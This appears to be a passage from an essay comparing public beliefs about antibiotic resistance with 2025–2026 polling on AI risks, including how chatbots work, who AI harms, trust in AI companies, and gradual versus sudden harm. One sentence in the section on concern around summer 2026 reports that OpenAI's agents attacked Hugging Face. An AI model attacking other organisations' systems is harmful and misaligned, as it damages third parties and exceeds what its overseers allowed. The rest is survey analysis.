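A GP may write an unnecessary prescription to avoid an argument with a patient. Sabuncu and colleagues think the French programme succeeded because it persuaded patients not to ask for antibiotics as well as doctors not to prescribe them. Reviews for *Antimicrobial resistance changing risk-related behaviours in the general population*, from NICE, which issues health guidance in England, provide strong evidence that educating both clinicians and the public reduces prescribing, but the evidence doesn't show which parts of the programmes matter most.

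Doctors can also give a patient a delayed prescription, asking her to wait a few days and take the antibiotic only if she doesn't improve. *Systematic review of patient-oriented interventions to reduce unnecessary use of antibiotics* and five earlier reviews all found that this reduces antibiotic use. Reviews have reached different conclusions about whether educating patients does. A delayed prescription requires the patient to be willing to wait, but she doesn't have to know that the bacteria become resistant, rather than her body.

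Governments may also need public support to pass and keep restrictions. Farmers and drug companies know what a restriction will cost them, while the people it protects may not know that it exists. Support rose in the deliberative polls described earlier, which is some evidence that understanding could help, but nobody has shown that the increase led a government to adopt or keep a rule. Britain, however, restricted penicillin before most of the public could have known much about resistance.

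Individual choice matters more where people can buy antibiotics freely. *Antibiotics' Use in Thailand* (Siltrakool, Berrou and colleagues, 2021) reports that patients there can still get antibiotics from a pharmacy without a prescription. Even then, the pharmacist could refuse to sell them. In the Thai and Lao surveys, village shops and traditional healers supplied only about a fifth of the antibiotics that the researchers could confirm, so clinics, hospitals and pharmacies could influence most of the rest.

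Some people also overuse antibiotics because they can't afford to be ill. Haenssgen, Charoenboon and colleagues give the example of a factory worker who takes them in desperation to keep her job. Telling her about resistance would not replace her wages while she recovers. The researchers suggest that paid sick leave and unemployment insurance might reduce use more effectively, but acknowledge there is little evidence yet.

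The public's misunderstanding therefore probably causes some unnecessary antibiotic use, but correcting it is not enough to reduce resistance and is not always necessary. The same may be true of AI risks that come from a few developers. A government can require safety tests or restrict a dangerous product without the public understanding the technology, much as China could ban colistin in animal feed. Everyday chatbot use is harder to control because no one has to approve it, as a doctor approves a prescription. A hospital can make its doctors do some colonoscopies without AI, and a school can set exams without it, but no doctor or institution controls how much a person uses AI to write her letters at home. The developer could limit her use, but it may earn more when she uses the product more, so its incentives are closer to a drug company's than to a doctor's.

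For this kind of dependence, what people know could matter more than it does for antibiotics, because fewer institutions can make the decision for them. The French campaign suggests that people might need only a simple rule about when to hold back, not a full account of how the harm builds up. But doctors in 2002 already knew that antibiotics don't cure viral infections, so they could tell patients which uses were safe to give up. Researchers can't yet identify such uses of AI, and a slogan telling people to use AI less could lead them to give up benefits to prevent a harm that may not exist.

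## How the public understands AI

Polls from 2025 and 2026 can partly test the prediction that the public will misread diffuse AI risk. Surveys have found four common beliefs about antibiotic resistance that experts consider mistaken, and each may have a counterpart in beliefs about AI.

| Belief about resistance | Counterpart for AI | Closest polling |
|---|---|---|
| The body becomes resistant | A wrong idea of how AI works or how its harm builds up | How chatbots produce answers |
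| Only regular users of antibiotics are at risk | AI harms only people who use it heavily | Worry among users and non-users |
| Taking antibiotics correctly keeps a person safe | Using AI carefully keeps a person safe | Apparently none |
| Medical experts will solve the problem in time | Experts will get AI under control in time | Trust in companies and government |

### What people think a chatbot does

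In 2025 the Searchlight Institute, a US think tank, asked Americans what an AI system is doing when it answers a question. Mishra (2026), in *How do people think AI works?*, reports that 45% thought it was looking up the exact answer in a database. Only 28% chose the correct description, that it guesses which words should come next from patterns it has learned. Another 21% thought it followed a script of prewritten responses, and 6% thought a person in the background wrote each answer. Regular users did no better, with 27% correct. Like patients who take antibiotics without learning about bacteria, people evidently don't learn how a chatbot works by using it.

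The question was closed, and the four shares add up to 100%, with none left for "don't know". Someone who ruled out the hidden-person answer and guessed among the other three would be right a third of the time. The 28% may include many lucky guesses, and the 45% may include many people who had never thought about the question. The database answer is also understandable, because many chatbots can now search the web before they reply.

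*Where Information Comes From*, a study by the news and technology research centre CNTI, found that people in the United States and India had no clear words for how chatbots process information when they answered open-ended questions. They talked about "thinking" and "reading" instead. Some may believe that chatbots think, while others were probably just using a convenient word. As with antibiotic resistance, it is hard to tell whether people hold a wrong belief or none at all.

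Both results fit the expectation that people explain a hidden process by comparing it to something they already know, here a search engine or a human mind. Films provide another familiar model. Eileen Yam of the Pew Research Center told the podcast host Rob Wiblin that a notable share of answers to Pew's open-ended questions mentioned *The Terminator* or *2001: A Space Odyssey*.

But the resistant-body belief is a mistake about how a harm arises, and the Searchlight question wasn't about harm. People can know how a chatbot chooses its words without having considered what happens when many offices rely on it, while someone who imagines a database might still see that junior lawyers who depend on it will learn less. A closer counterpart would be a question about how AI might make a profession less skilled, with possible answers including a faulty product, a few careless users and many uses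 that each look harmless. Pollsters don't seem to have asked anything like this.

### Who people expect AI to harm

There is better evidence on whether people think AI will harm others more than themselves. Travis M.'s *What concerns people about AI?*, a study by the website Clearer Thinking, surveyed 403 Americans online in October 2025. It found that 43% were more concerned about AI's effects on society than on their own lives, while only 2.4% were more concerned about the effects on their own lives. The sample wasn't representative, but a larger poll found a similar pattern. ABC News' *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* (2026) reports that 57% of 2,545 US adults called AI bad for society and 49% called it bad for them personally. That 8-point gap is about as large as the one Grailey and colleagues found in the UK after showing people a poster about antibiotic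 resistance.

The gap looks much larger for jobs. Government Technology's *How many Americans are worried that AI will make their jobs obsolete?* (2026) reports a March 2026 Quinnipiac University poll in which 70% of Americans expected AI to reduce job opportunities, but only 30% feared it would make their own job obsolete. In April 2025, those figures were 56% and 21%. Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) has similar results, with 58% expecting a negative effect on jobs and 29% worried about losing their own job or hours. But 30% of the people asked about their own job weren't working. Among those who were, about 41% were worried.

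Even if far more people expect AI to reduce the number of jobs than expect to lose their own, they may all be right. If AI eliminated one job in ten, every worker could correctly expect fewer jobs while nine in ten correctly expected to keep theirs.

A survey in Poland is a better test because it asked about risk to particular people. Poland Insight's *AI Won't Replace Me* reports that a representative sample rated the risk from AI lowest for themselves and those close to them, higher for someone in their city, higher again for a fellow citizen, and highest for a person anywhere in the world. Paweł Muniak, a psychologist at SWPS University, attributes this to unrealistic optimism, the belief that bad events are more likely to happen to other people.

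The respondents seem to have misjudged the risk to themselves or to others. They represent Poland's citizens, so their own risks should average about the same as a typical citizen's. If they rated their own risk lower on average, they underrated it or overrated everyone else's, whatever the true danger from AI. However, Poland Insight gives no figures, so the difference may be small, and people may have used the scale to express worry rather than to estimate a probability. With those reservations, this finding is the closest match between the public's view of AI and the belief that antibiotic resistance is somebody else's problem.

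Pollsters don't seem to have asked whether people think AI endangers only its heavy users. If non-users believed this, they would probably be the least worried group, but they were the most pessimistic in the Annenberg survey. Among people who hadn't used AI in the past month, 54% expected it to have a negative effect on the United States over ten years, compared with 29% of heavy users. However, the question was about the country rather than personal risk, and some people may avoid AI because they dislike it.

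Worry about one's own job shows no clear pattern by level of AI use. Among employed people, 46% of non-users, 39% of light users and 42% of heavy users were worried, and the figure for non-users comes from only about 110 people. *Substance or Spectacle?*, which uses an older Pew survey, found that heavy users worried more about themselves than light users did, although the two groups were equally worried about workers in general. Heavy users may have jobs that AI can do more of. An employer can also use AI to replace someone who has never used a chatbot, so worry about jobs is a poor test of the belief. Worry about losing skills would be a better test, because that loss depends on how much a person uses AI.

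No one seems to have asked whether people think careful use of AI protects them. A poll could ask whether they agree that "AI won't weaken my judgment as long as I check its answers", but it would be hard to say that those who agreed were wrong. A patient who takes antibiotics correctly can still catch a resistant infection from someone else, whereas a doctor who regularly works without AI may keep her skill. The same care wouldn't protect her from fake reviews or from losing her job, so a useful poll question would have to name the harm.

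### Whether people expect somebody to solve it

Most of WHO's respondents expected medical experts to solve the problem of resistance in time, but Americans don't seem to be counting on AI companies in the same way. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published on 30 September, found that 74% had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies, including 45% who had none. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll that ended on 20 September, 73% worried that the companies hadn't gone far enough to prevent serious harm, according to The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough*. Pew Research Center's *Few Americans have confidence in tech company leaders* (2026) found that 33% had confidence in tech leaders in November, a lower share than for any other group the survey asked about.

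Trust in government is somewhat higher but still limited. CBS News' *Most Americans doubt U.S. government will ensure AI is used appropriately* (2026) reports that in May, two-thirds of adults doubted that government policy would ensure appropriate use of AI. Pew Research Center's *Republicans, Democrats now equally concerned about AI in daily life* found that 44% trusted the United States to regulate AI effectively, while 47% had little or no trust that it would.

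These polls count against the fourth prediction, but they don't test it directly. WHO asked about medical experts, not drug companies, and a company's chief executive is a poor substitute for an independent scientist. People can also distrust companies and still expect others to succeed. In the September Quinnipiac poll, 86% supported requiring AI companies to meet independent safety standards, so many people may think somebody else could control the technology. Pollsters don't seem to have asked whether people expect researchers to solve AI's problems before they become serious.

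Future of Life Institute (2025), a poll by a group that campaigns for tighter control of AI, found that Americans who scored low on knowledge of AI were more likely to rely on AI companies for guidance on how to develop it, as were those who described themselves as experienced with AI. Familiarity with AI and knowledge of it may therefore have opposite effects on trust in these companies.

People may also feel similarly helpless about AI and antibiotic resistance. In the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026), a Minnesota truck driver who feared losing his job to self-driving trucks said of AI, "I really don't have anything I can do to control it." More than half of WHO's respondents felt much the same about resistance. The truck driver has more reason to feel helpless than they did, though, because only a few firms decide how to build the most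 capable systems.

### Concern before and after the summer of 2026

The most obvious evidence against the prediction is that, in poll after poll, people say they are worried about AI. Roser (2026), in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*, compared five US surveys and found the same balance of opinion in all of them. But the numbers depended heavily on how the questions were worded and which answers were offered, as other recent polls confirm.

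| US poll, 2026 | Negative about AI | Positive | Neither, unsure or no answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| ABC/Washington Post/Ipsos, October | 57% | 42% | 1% |
| Pew, cited by Roser | 52% | 9% | 39% |
| Reuters/Ipsos, September | 39% | 11% | 50% |
| Annenberg, June–July | 39% | 18% | 43% |

The Reuters/Ipsos and ABC polls were about three weeks apart, yet the share with a positive view of AI was 11% in the Reuters/Ipsos poll and 42% in the ABC poll. Almost all of ABC's respondents chose either good or bad, while half of the Reuters/Ipsos respondents chose neither. Many people evidently have no firm opinion, and a good many of them say AI is good for society when they have to choose. The 57% who said it was bad in the ABC poll are therefore weaker evidence of settled alarm than they seem.

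Polls about the worst outcomes vary just as much. In Quinnipiac's September poll, 73% were very or somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. Two weeks later, 33% of ABC's respondents said there was a high risk of human extinction. The two results are compatible, since people can be somewhat concerned about something they think unlikely, and only 38% in the Quinnipiac poll were very concerned. Quoting the 73% as the share of Americans who expect a catastrophe would repeat the error of taking at face value WHO's figure of 76% for the belief that the body becomes resistant to antibiotics.

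The events of the summer don't seem to have changed how people expect AI to affect their own lives. Birnbaum (2026), in *More than half of the U.S. says AI is likely to harm*, reports that 55% of Americans thought in March that AI would do more harm than good in their day-to-day lives, up 11 points from a year earlier. By the end of September, after OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face and OpenAI's competitors had called for a slowdown, the figure was 53%. The share who told Reuters/Ipsos that AI was having a negative effect on society rose from 36% in August to 39% in September, but the September poll had 1,277 respondents, so the rise could be chance. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) did report growing concern that month, so other questions may have captured a change that these two missed.

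The public's high concern about AI contradicts a prediction that people will be complacent about it. But large majorities also call antibiotic resistance serious, so concern doesn't distinguish the two cases very well. Awareness differs more clearly. Only 5% of Annenberg's respondents had heard nothing at all about AI, whereas 41% of French adults had never heard of antibiotic resistance. However, people can hear about AI every day without hearing about its gradual risks.

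### Gradual and sudden harm

No study seems to have directly asked people to compare gradual and sudden harm from AI. The experiments by Hoes and Gilardi come close. Neuroscience News reports that their participants were much more concerned about immediate harms than about catastrophic ones. But an immediate harm isn't necessarily gradual. A voice-cloning scam can empty someone's bank account in an afternoon, while biased hiring software may harm applicants over many years.

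The Clearer Thinking study allows a rougher comparison. Its 403 participants saw 16 possible concerns in random order and rated each from 0 ("not at all concerned") to 4 ("extremely concerned"). About half saw a one-sentence definition of each concern, and the others also read a longer description with examples. The concerns included "ceding of more and more control to AIs", which is close to gradual disempowerment, and superintelligence, the standard example of sudden risk. The ranks below run from most to least concerning.

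| Concern | Rank of 16 | Mostly gradual? |
|---|---|---|
| Misinformation | 1 | Yes |
| Loss of jobs | 4 | Either |
| Ceding control to AI | 7 | Yes |
| Inequality | 11 | Yes |
| Superintelligence | 13 | No |
| Low-quality AI content | 14 | Yes |
| Relationships with AI | 15 | Yes |

Gradual harms ranked near both the top and the bottom of the list, so people don't seem to dismiss a danger just because it builds up slowly. Gradual loss of control even ranked above superintelligence. The exact order means little, because many of the middle ranks were too close to separate. Only misinformation, scams and authoritarian control ranked clearly above most of the others.

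Rankings also show how little a high percentage can mean by itself. Newsmax's *71% Fear AI Will Permanently Take Workers' Jobs* (2025) reports that two-thirds of 4,446 Americans told Reuters/Ipsos in August 2025 that they were worried people would abandon relationships with others for AI companions. Two months later, relationships with AI ranked second to last in the Clearer Thinking study. Most people worry about this when a pollster asks, but they worry more about nearly everything else on the list.

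The October ABC poll is the best recent evidence of concern about a gradual harm. Respondents said whether they considered several possible results of AI's growth a high risk.

- AI hacking secure computer systems: 73%
- Eliminating many jobs: 65%
- People losing the ability to make their own decisions without AI: 62%
- Increasing economic inequality: 54%
- Human extinction: 33%

More people saw a high risk of hacking than of any other danger, perhaps because it had been in the news all summer. But nearly as many saw a high risk of something that would happen slowly, with no culprit and no single event to report. This suggests that people can recognise gradual dangers too.

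People who report concern about a particular AI danger may be expressing a general dislike of AI rather than judging that danger on its merits. In the Clearer Thinking study, people who worried about one danger tended to worry about the others too. The average correlation between any two concerns was 0.48, on a scale where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one, and a single factor accounted for about half of the variation in the answers. Reading the longer descriptions raised average concern by only 0.14 points, which could be chance. Some of the correlation may also come from people who choose high numbers on any scale.

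An open question would help separate the two, because someone who understood gradual harm could describe a case of it without a list to choose from. A few of the people quoted in the Los Angeles Times do this, including one who said that AI would be "overused" and could make people lazy and less connected to one another. These quotations show that some people think about gradual harm unprompted, but not how many, because a journalist chose them.

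*From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) tested which messages about AI might lead people to act. It reports that among 1,063 respondents, messages about jobs and children had the most potential to mobilise people, while messages about existential risk performed worst in every demographic group. It suggests that people avoid thinking about death, underestimate exponential growth and can't easily relate extinction to themselves. If that is right, the public may find sudden catastrophe harder to take in than gradual harm, which is the opposite of what the comparison with antibiotics implies. However, people can fully believe a message without being moved to act on it.

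Poll questions may be making diffuse risk harder to see. In September, Quinnipiac asked whether people were more concerned about humans using AI to do harm (52%) or about autonomous AI agents doing it (33%). CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) describes a poll with a similar pair of questions, about AI acting on its own to harm people and about people using it to harm others. All of these options involve harm with an identifiable culprit, so respondents who most feared the combined effect that a billion harmless-looking uses might have had no answer to choose.

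### Which answers count as mistakes

Researchers can call it an error to believe that the body becomes resistant to antibiotics, because laboratory tests can show that the bacteria have changed. Searchlight's question about how chatbots generate text also has a right answer, since developers know how the process works. But nobody can yet say whether AI will slowly erode skills, trust or human control, and experts disagree about how much that would matter.

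In another part of the survey behind *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, 1,345 researchers rated how much concern 11 scenarios deserved over the next thirty years. The spread of false information drew "substantial" or "extreme" concern from 86% of them and worsening inequality from 71%, and every scenario drew that level of concern from more than 30%. Researchers are therefore close to a consensus that misinformation deserves attention, and the Clearer Thinking participants also put it first. But a researcher could give a high rating to something likely or to something improbable but disastrous, so the ratings don't show agreement about what will happen. Where a third of researchers are seriously concerned about a scenario and the others aren't, no answer from the public about how much concern it deserves is clearly wrong.

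Experts are also more hopeful than the public overall. *Experts and the public have radically different visions of an automated future* (Petrova, 2026) describes a survey by Philipp Brauner and colleagues at RWTH Aachen University in which experts gave more weight to AI's benefits and less to its hazards than other people did. This could mean that the public is too gloomy, that people who work on AI think well of it, or that they benefit from it more.

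Diffuse AI risk has no obvious experts. Bacteriologists study antibiotic resistance directly, but people who build language models have no special knowledge of how loneliness develops or how law firms train their staff. Economists, psychologists and doctors know more about these harms, but the conflicting colonoscopy studies suggest that they often can't settle the matter either.

Without a consensus, some of the predicted errors can't be scored. The belief that only heavy users are at risk is false for job losses, but it may be nearly true for loss of skill. The belief that experts will get AI under control in time is a forecast, and nobody can score it until that time has passed. The same applies to the WHO survey statement that medical experts will solve antibiotic resistance before it becomes too serious, so agreeing with it was a less clear mistake than believing that the body becomes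 resistant to antibiotics.

Pollsters could avoid the problem by asking people to predict something that somebody will later measure. For example, they could ask whether experienced Norwegian doctors working without software will find fewer growths five years from now than they do today. Data from Gastronet could eventually show whose predictions were wrong, including those of experts.
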